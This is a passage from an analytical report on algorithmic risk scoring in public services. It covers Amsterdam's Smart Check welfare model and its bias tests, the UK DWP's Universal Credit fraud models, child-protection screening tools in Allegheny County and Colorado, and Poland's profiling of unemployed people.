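Lighthouse puts the result more strongly, writing that where base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias in the false discovery rate, in the share of people flagged, or in both. The model's own figures allow a counterexample. If the city had discarded about 35 per cent of the non-Dutch flags at random, it would have flagged both groups equally often, and the gap in false positive rates would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to about 3. The false discovery rates would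 not have changed. The city would have missed a third of the non-Dutch cases it had been finding, and it would have had to treat people differently by nationality. This is therefore not a recommendation, but it shows that an agency can sometimes narrow one gap without widening the others if it accepts finding fewer cases.

### Testing on past applications

Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants. When an agency tests a model this way, the model's mistakes take up staff time but do not affect claimants. For applications the model did not flag, the test treated the caseworkers' original judgement as correct, so it was better at counting wrong flags than missed cases.

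In the first results, from May 2022, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. These disparities appeared even though nationality and gender were not among the model's 15 features.

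The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse found that, overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose staff labelled 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality as worth investigating, and 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of about 0.83 makes both sets count as 50. The remaining 60 Western cases get a weight of about 0.83 and the remaining 40 non-Western cases get 1.25, so each of these sets also counts as 50. The two nationality groups then have the same base rate, so facts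 that only distinguish between them are less useful to the model.

As intended, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates widened, as one would expect if the model now needed stronger evidence to flag a non-Dutch applicant and weaker evidence to flag a Dutch one. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse under the new one. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

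Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to people with a migration background as a whole and still discriminate against the women among them, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. An agency can test for bias against any group it thinks of, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each, which makes error rates harder to measure.

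### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications, with real investigations to follow. The sources give different dates. City officials had planned to start in March, the register entry gives both April to July and an end date of September, and Lighthouse gives June to August.

The model failed on both of the city's criteria. It led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

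Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants. A rough calculation supports this. In the results for Dutch applicants above, the original model had a hit rate of 44 per cent and a false positive rate of 26 per cent. If these rates held in a population with a base rate of 7 per cent, the model would correctly flag 3 of every 100 applicants and wrongly flag 24. It would send almost four times as many people to investigators as the caseworkers did, and nearly nine in ten of them would be wrongly flagged. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained or removed the reversed bias.

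The pilot's design makes the reversal hard to interpret. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications. The two accounts may be consistent, because the register entry describes an enforcement officer checking each application the model flagged. But those checks cannot show which applications caseworkers would have selected on their own.

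The pilot had no group of applications that only caseworkers screened, so the city had to compare its results with the caseworkers' earlier screening. Any difference could come from the model, from changes in who applied, or from changes in how strictly officials judged a flag. The pilot showed the same bias against women and Dutch nationals that the city had earlier found in its caseworkers. The reweighting may have overcorrected, at least for nationality, or the officials who judged the flags in 2023 may have brought their own habits to the task. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone, it could have seen whether they showed the same bias that summer.

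Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied and that the model wrongly flagged 132 of the women and 108 of the men, or 22 per cent more women than men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pilot in ten. Small differences also call for caution because the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it re-ran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse.

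Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But according to de Koning, the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

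The public register does not reflect what the city learned. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025 and marked Smart Check as out of use. But it still lists the advantages they had hoped for, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process, judges applications better than staff and causes fewer needless investigations. A resident who read the entry would conclude that the city had given up a fairer and more accurate system, without learning why.

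### Whether the city should have tried

In one view, Amsterdam's assessment worked, because officials looked for bias, found it and ended the pilot after a few months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. De Koning valued the city's willingness to "see if it was going to work" instead of insisting that it must work.

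Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021 and opposed it. Its comments led the designers to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's own figures are roughly consistent with that estimate, since caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of claimants and more than half of investigations found nothing.

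The city went ahead. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was due to start, and one of its members, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its vote. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the group, described a practical concern: "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The pilot gave no sign of an advantage.

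De Zwart made the more fundamental objection that past data cannot legitimately be used to judge what citizens will do. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Strictly, Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained an error, which is less speculative than forecasting behaviour. But even with better statistics, it would still have exposed people to investigation because they resembled others whom officials had once found suspicious.

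Some critics believe agencies could identify bad models earlier by examining their inputs. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) make this argument about Rotterdam's model, which used 315 variables, including some related to language courses, neighbourhood and motherhood. They trace these categories to older Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare. Examining the inputs could have exposed Rotterdam's problem before anyone was harmed. It would have been less useful in Amsterdam, where the designers had already removed the obvious categories and the model was still biased, first in one direction and then in the other.

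Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair either, because applications went back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

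Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Participation Council had always maintained this. Without defending the caseworkers, the council's members wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the constant demand for documents and the distrust that claimants face. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

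The tests showed that the model was not good enough, but they could not show whether the city should score applicants at all. The Participation Council had answered that question two months before the first bias results came in. If the city council had debated the question first, it might have saved the money, or at least agreed in advance what result would justify continuing. Bodaar now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants in Amsterdam.

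### Britain's Universal Credit models

Britain's welfare department, the DWP, has used a comparable model since 2021. It scores requests for a Universal Credit advance, a repayable sum that helps new claimants until their first regular payment. An early internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and that the department agreed to publish its bias analysis.

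DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a published assessment covering the year to March 2025, describes a control that Amsterdam's pilot lacked. Officials receive high-risk requests mixed with a random sample that includes low-risk ones. They do not see the score or know whether the model selected the request, so they cannot simply defer to the model. The department compared the results and found that the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud.

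For each group, the department calculated how likely the model was to refer a request to an official, and how likely the official was to reject a referred request. A rejection counts as a correct referral. The department expressed both likelihoods as ratios to those of a comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
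| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. By that standard the model did badly with older claimants, because it referred them more often but those referrals were less often correct. The department noted that officials rejected about the same share of referred requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals.

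Amsterdam's measure gives a worse result. If the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and those referrals are correct no more often, it also wrongly refers them at least 2.27 times as often. The result for couples is not clearly good either. If 30 per cent of the referrals of single claimants were correct, only about 7 per cent of the referrals of couples would be. The model would then wrongly refer couples about 10 per cent more often than single people, even though it referred them less often overall.

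Age was the only characteristic protected by British equality law that the department could test. Too few of the referred claimants had answered its optional questions about matters such as ethnicity and disability. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

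The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that the department had used classified information to assure the watchdog that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This answers only part of the concern, because Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its error rates still differed by nationality.

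The department saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It pointed out that an official makes every decision and that legitimate claimants whom the model refers typically wait only one extra day. That makes a false positive much less harmful than in Amsterdam, although even a day's delay may matter to someone without money for food. The benefits are small too. Trendall reports that the department told Parliament the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. A researcher at the Public Law Project questioned whether such savings justify the tool.

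A newer model could affect people's continuing income. In November 2026 the department was testing AI to choose existing Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026). The department said staff would make all the decisions. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that such a review checks whether a claimant is getting the right amount, and can uncover an underpayment as well as fraud.

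In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed by protected characteristic. A minister replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures for any group. The statement is compatible with the test, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation. But the minister also listed the expansion of these reviews among the department's measures against fraud, and a claimant who has to produce the documents may not notice the difference.

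The department already has a benchmark for the new model. According to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the British child poverty charity CPAG, the department expected reviews to find about 30 per cent of the selected claims incorrect, so about seven in ten reviewed claimants would have been receiving the right amount. A model that raised the share of incorrect claims among those selected could spare many people a needless review, as long as the department did not use the gain to review more claims. It might still shift the remaining mistakes onto particular groups. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the department's analyses of other pilot models also found disparities.

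Error rates do not measure how a review affects the claimant. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the scheme, which will reach millions of people, and includes interviews with 22 claimants who had gone through a review. In December 2026 a disabled woman said that repeated reviews had "destroyed" her life, although the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts, according to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026). One account cannot establish how often this happens. But the department's published method counts only referrals, rejections and days of delay, so it would not distinguish a review that made someone ill from one that took an afternoon.

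## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Researchers in American child protection have gone further than the DWP by measuring what later happened to the children whom a tool scored. Most of their work concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used since August 2016 in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh, and a similar tool in Colorado. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare. A needless investigation can traumatise a family, and failing to investigate when needed can leave a child in danger.

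### What the call screeners decide

Under Pennsylvania law, the county must investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. If a caller reports neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, the county can choose whether to investigate. About three-quarters of the 15,768 reports in 2017 were of this second kind, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A call screener spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

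Before the decision, the screener has to generate a risk score from 1 to 20. The software draws on a county database that links 21 sources, including child-welfare files, jail bookings, juvenile probation and publicly funded treatment for addiction and mental illness. The first version also used public-benefits records. The second, in use since late 2018, dropped these because the data had changed too much over time, and added birth records and the allegation itself (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). In 2017 about one report in ten got no score, because the county held nothing on the family beyond details such as age and address.

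The score estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this prediction, partly because custody disputes can produce many calls about the same issue. A score of 20 puts a child among the 5 per cent with the highest predicted risk. When a report covers several children, the screener sees the highest score among them.

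In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could override this. The second version has a high-risk protocol for reports with a score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or younger, which make up 24 per cent of reports. For these, the software selects an investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. The software recommends closing another 4 per cent of reports, those with scores of 10 or less and no child under 12. Staff get no recommendation for the rest.

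Supervisors often used their discretion to override the tool. While the first version was in use, the county investigated only 61 per cent of the "mandatory" reports, but 31 per cent of reports with low scores.

### Children whom nobody visited

Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records of children named in reports between 2010 and 2014, but trained the second version on the 45,801 that the county had investigated. For the other 44 per cent, nobody knew what an investigator would have found.

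Leaving these records out can distort the model. Suppose the county receives 1,000 reports about families with a long county file and 1,000 about families without one, and that in each group 50 families have a child who needs to be removed. Screeners investigate 600 families from the first group and find 45 of the 50. They investigate only 200 from the second, those with the most alarming calls, and find 40. Among investigated families, the share with a child who needs to be removed is 7.5 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, but among all reported families it is 5 per cent in both. If screeners had different habits, the first group could appear to be at higher risk instead.

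A high score can also help cause the removal it predicts, because a family that nobody visits is less likely to lose a child. The county responds that the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides on removals and parents, children and the county all have lawyers. But the judge rules only on cases that reach court.

Hospital records partly avoid the problem because they include children whom the county never visited. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The odds that a child was treated for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. The figure was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children, so a high score was a weaker sign of injury for a Black child.

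As a check, the researchers also looked at hospital visits for cancer, which neglect does not cause, and found no strong link to risk scores overall. Among non-Black children, however, the odds of such a visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, a difference that chance does not easily explain. Part of the link between scores and injuries may therefore come from something other than danger at home, such as differences in how families use the hospital.

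### When the screen displayed the wrong score

In the first version of the software, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so it calculated scores as if certain events in a family's past had never happened. This fault allowed a test that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports in which staff had a choice, compared them with the scores shown on screen, and found that most of the errors were small.

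Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. If staff had simply followed the screen, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second. The investigators had no access to the score, so it could not have influenced them.

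Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, so children were better protected from scoring errors than families were. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all families whom the software labelled "mandatory", and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. At lower displayed scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like families with correct ones.

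The results do not prove that staff noticed the errors. They had heard the call and could open the original records, so their own judgement would have tracked the correct score even if they had ignored the score on the screen. But they did not ignore it altogether. When a report's correct score was high enough for the "mandatory" label, staff investigated it 58 per cent of the time before the tool's launch and 71 per cent afterwards.

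De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned the job without a score, and that recruits who have always had one may rely on it more. The study also uses the correctly calculated score as its standard, but that score can still be wrong about a family. In American courts, overrides have sometimes made matters worse, with judges departing from low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

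### Racial disparity depends on the comparison

In 2022 a team at Carnegie Mellon and other universities compared the workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The county then told the team that the variable it had used to identify children contained errors, and sent new data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the new data. It assumes that, under the score alone, the county would investigate every child in the high-risk category. The last row below applies a stricter rule to the same data, under which the county would investigate only children at the "mandatory" level.

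| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Relying on the score alone would have more than doubled the racial gap in investigations. Part of the increase arises because the rule would have led to more investigations, covering about 59 per cent of Black and white children combined, compared with the workers' 47 per cent. But this cannot explain the whole increase, because the stricter rule, which would have covered only 27 per cent, also produces a wider gap than the workers did.

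Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the racial disparity that the tool alone would have produced. But the gap hardly changed from what it had been at the agency before the tool was introduced. The first comparison is useful to an official considering full automation, and the second to a resident who wants to know how the tool affected Black families. Neither is enough to establish whether a gap is unfair, because that also depends on how many children in each group were in danger. Amsterdam had faced the same difficulty with its base rates.

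The corrected data reversed another finding. In the first analysis, the score alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. In the second, the score was correct for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate. They also doubt that the measure is fair to the workers, who were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

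### A comparison group for the county's own results

The county spent about $405,000, a third of the tool's $1.19 million cost, on outside evaluations. In the main one, Stanford researchers compared about 31,000 children reported in the 18 months before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. They found no significant rise in the share of children investigated. But a larger share of the investigated children had a case opened or, if not, were reported again within 60 days, which suggests that screeners had become better at choosing which children to investigate.

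As in Amsterdam's pilot, a comparison with earlier years could not separate the tool's effect from other changes. A second evaluation, reported in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), therefore added a comparison group of children in abuse reports that the county must investigate whatever the score.

After the county introduced the tool, the chance that an investigation of a discretionary report led to an open case fell by 20 per cent. But the same chance fell by 18.4 per cent for compulsory investigations, which the tool could not have affected, so almost all of the change probably came from other county policies. Subtracting the change in one group from the change in the other gives a difference-in-differences estimate, which is valid only if the two groups would have changed alike without the tool.

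Some results favoured the tool. New reports about the same child within six months became rarer after discretionary reports and more common after compulsory ones. Removals from home fell among discretionary reports, with a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large) below 0.001. They fell by less among compulsory reports, with a p-value of 0.801. This difference in removals is weaker evidence for the tool than it appears, because the compulsory group is much smaller, which makes a real fall there harder to distinguish from chance, and the county's summary gives no direct test of whether the two groups changed differently.

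The later period also ran from October 2019 to March 2021, mostly during the pandemic. If lockdowns affected reports of neglect differently from reports of abuse, the comparison group cannot remove that effect.

The evaluation found that the gap between Black and white children in opened cases had shrunk by 92 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for compulsory reports. The county says other independent research agrees, and cites an early version of a paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024). *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* used difference-in-differences on Allegheny's data and found that the gap had shrunk by 91 per cent. The method may be sound, but two of the three researchers had helped to build the tool.

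In the first evaluation, the racial gap in opened cases shrank largely because the county opened more cases for white children. The narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the county left more Black families alone, and it was an improvement only if the white children in those additional cases needed help.

### The Colorado trial

Allegheny decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons. *Better Together?* describes one that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. There, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports and choose about 30 per cent for investigation. The tool used past records, but not the current allegation, to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years.

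When a household first appeared in the trial, the software assigned it at random to one of two groups. The team could see the scores for households in the first group, and discussed those in the second as usual, without scores. Siblings had to be in the same group because a single investigation covers the whole household. Households also kept their assignment if someone reported them again. Another trial had assigned whole teams by the day, so a family with several reports could move between groups, which made the groups harder to compare.

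Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded, so a later difference beyond chance must come from access to the score. Grimon and Mills counted every child whose team had access to the score, even if the team never looked at it. This measures the effect of offering the tool, which is the decision an agency controls. Teams noted the score in at least 73 per cent of cases. If the tool had no effect in the remaining cases, its effect where teams used it was about a third larger than the average across all cases.

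The researchers then followed the children through hospital records from the whole state, whether or not the county had investigated.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Admissions with confirmed maltreatment per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
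| Children in the worst 1 per cent for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

Confirmed maltreatment is the most direct measure, but it is so rare that the trial had little chance of detecting a change. Grimon and Mills therefore combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children whom the county removed from their homes during the trial and those it did not.

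The finding is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had named the six components in advance, but not the index or the "worst 1 per cent" measure. A simple count of separate hospital visits for any of the six reasons showed a 13 per cent fall (p = 0.100). However, all six components moved in the same direction. A temporary fault also kept the team from seeing the score for about one child in nine in the first group, and these children did no better than those in the second group. This suggests that the benefit came from the score.

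### How the teams used the score

The teams chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Investigators found an injury in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent. Children the teams decided not to investigate also had less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the other group.

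The meeting notes give some idea of why. With a score available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained "unclear" or a question mark. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed, but the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the history.

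Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, similarly found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that workers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and ignored the context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score. Wildeman therefore expects such tools to have modest effects. In Colorado, however, children's outcomes improved although decisions did not follow the score more closely, so an agency that measured only how often staff complied would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

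### Which families gained, and what the trial left out

When teams in Colorado did not have the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score, a difference that almost disappeared when they had it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all Black children, the score reduced the investigation rate by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise.

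Differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, but this could be due to chance. Allegheny County's summary lists the reduction as statistically significant, based on an early version of the Colorado study. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in their test and withdrawn that claim. An agency needs a far larger sample to measure effects by group than to measure only the average effect.

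The trial was also too small to find out whether the tool changed the number of removals, with only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 per cent change. Nor did it record what investigations were like for families. The hospital data capture a reduction in injuries, but not a child's fear when a stranger comes to inspect the home. Since the number of investigations stayed the same, the total burden may not have changed much, but the researchers could not tell whether the investigated families suffered more or less. Interviews with parents from both investigated and uninvestigated families would have helped to find out.

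### Poverty, disability and race in the data

Critics object that the Allegheny tool scores families on their use of public services. A parent whose addiction treatment is publicly funded leaves a record in the county's database, while one who pays a private clinic does not. The county replies that benefits lowered the score for 45 per cent of families in the first version, but this does not show how they affected the other families' scores. The second version dropped benefits, though for technical reasons, and in 2019 it still used past mental-health and addiction services. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were about as likely to investigate "mandatory" reports in poor neighbourhoods as in richer ones. This is reassuring about how staff override the tool, but it does not show whether the scores themselves are fair.

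The ACLU analysed the tool in 2023 and found higher scores for households with disabled residents and more investigations of Black families, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The Colorado tool excludes race, ethnicity and disability. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, it ranks the first higher about 76 per cent of the time, as does Allegheny's second version. This is a good reason to test whether Allegheny could exclude disability without losing accuracy, but it does not prove that it could, because the two counties differ.

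Allegheny's tool doesn't use race, because race did not improve its predictions. It does use earlier reports, including those that investigators never confirmed. If neighbours and teachers are quicker to report Black families, those families build up longer records for the same behaviour. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes research that makes this argument about over-surveillance. The county accepted part of the argument and stopped predicting new reports, because reporting is the most racially uneven step in the process. State law also requires the county to delete unfounded reports after a year and 120 days, after which the tool can no longer use them.

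### Who can see or challenge a score

Under the county's 2019 rules, only call screeners and their supervisors can see a score. Keeping it from investigators and judges protects families from some of the stigma, because investigators do not visit a home already knowing that the family scored high. But parents cannot see the score either, so if the file contains someone else's jail record, they cannot point this out before the county acts. Staff can report a score that looks wrong, and in a survey nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally came across one.

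After the screening decision, the county could show parents the records used to calculate a score without telling investigators the score itself. This might prevent later unnecessary visits, though not the first.

Outsiders can at least check the tool. The county published its methods, commissioned an ethical review before launch and gave data to researchers, including some who criticised the results. De-Arteaga and colleagues praised the county for disclosing the fault in the scores, which other organisations might have kept quiet.

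The US Justice Department has also taken an interest, according to an Associated Press headline listed on a campaign page, *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*. It is unclear whether this led to any finding. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists the reviews the county commissioned but mentions no federal inquiry. At the end of October 2026, the page still described the tool as in use and described the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm", although the model predicts removal by a court.

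### The argument against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang and colleagues reject the whole practice of deciding people's cases by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. They argue that its flaws recur across applications and are hard to fix with better engineering. They think developers should have to prove that such a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove that it is.

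They argue that an agency cannot learn from a prediction what its intervention will achieve. Another investigation would add little for a child with a score of 20 who already has weekly visits from a caseworker, while a single visit might reveal a fresh injury on a child with a score of 5. They add that the outcome recorded in the data, such as removal, may differ from the one that matters, such as harm. They also stress that prediction itself has limits. In Colorado, a child with the highest possible score had a 48 per cent chance of removal, so removal was still slightly less likely than not.

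The county and its ethicists answer that the tool should be compared with the practice it replaced. Before the launch, screeners closed one in four of the reports that the model would have sent for investigation. Nine in ten of the children whom the model rated highest-risk but screeners turned away were reported again within two years. Screeners also investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 per cent of these led to a removal. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research finding that some of the affected families and workers also see benefits in certain uses of such tools.

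These figures show that the old procedure made serious mistakes, but not that a score should decide. The Colorado trial provides the kind of proof Wang and colleagues ask for, and it supports a narrower use than Allegheny's. Workers there could see a score and were free to disregard it. Grimon and Mills examined whether the agency should also investigate every child who scored above a high threshold. When teams could not see the score, they turned away top-scoring children who later suffered a lot of harm. When teams could see it, the top-scoring children they turned away fared about as well as the average child, so compulsory investigation would have added little. This is an argument for showing staff the score and against making investigation the default for a quarter of all reports.

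Other researchers want agencies to use their data to improve the help that families get. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried this with a Canadian child-welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families under supervision too long. They used language models to search caseworkers' notes for signs that a family was meeting the goals in its plan. The models could help track routine progress, but they missed developments that only a trained social worker would recognise. Staff most wanted help with identifying those developments.

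## Do officials correct a wrong score?

Child-protection workers in Colorado and Allegheny County could disregard a score, and they often did. Officials elsewhere have formally had the same power but seldom used it. An agency that relies on its staff as a safeguard needs to know whether they notice when the software is wrong, and it cannot learn this from the number of overrides alone.

Research on automated advice describes both automation bias, where people trust the machine too much, and algorithm aversion, where they reject advice that would have improved their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the type of task and the level of automation help predict which tendency will dominate.

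### Poland's three profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". A clerk collected the data, partly in an interview at the computer. *Profiling the unemployed*, by Niklas, notes that some questions sounded open but weren't, such as the one about the main obstacle to returning to work, for which the program accepted only one of 22 prepared answers. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, the program gave each entry a score from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose the profile. It put 2 per cent of unemployed people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

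The profile determined what kinds of help a person could apply for. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that profiling shut many people out of job-market programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The clerk's power to change the profile was therefore the main protection against a mistake.

Clerks made little use of their power to change a profile. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, a sociologist who studied the job centres, found that frontline staff relied too much on the program, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Human in the loop*. In *How Context Matters* (2025), she traces the way staff oversee such a tool to government policy, the organisation, the staff's professional standards and the technology. The clerks' everyday incentives probably mattered too. Changing a profile takes time, and the clerk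 may have to justify the change to a manager, whereas accepting the profile takes one click and raises no questions.

The profiles were unsound despite the lack of overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a technique for measuring personal traits from answers to questions. They had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses.

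Poland's constitutional court struck down the scheme because the government had put the rules on the use of people's data in a ministerial regulation, when they belonged in a statute. A statistically sound tool would have failed on the same ground, and this faulty one might have survived if parliament had written its rules into law.

### Spain's danger ratings

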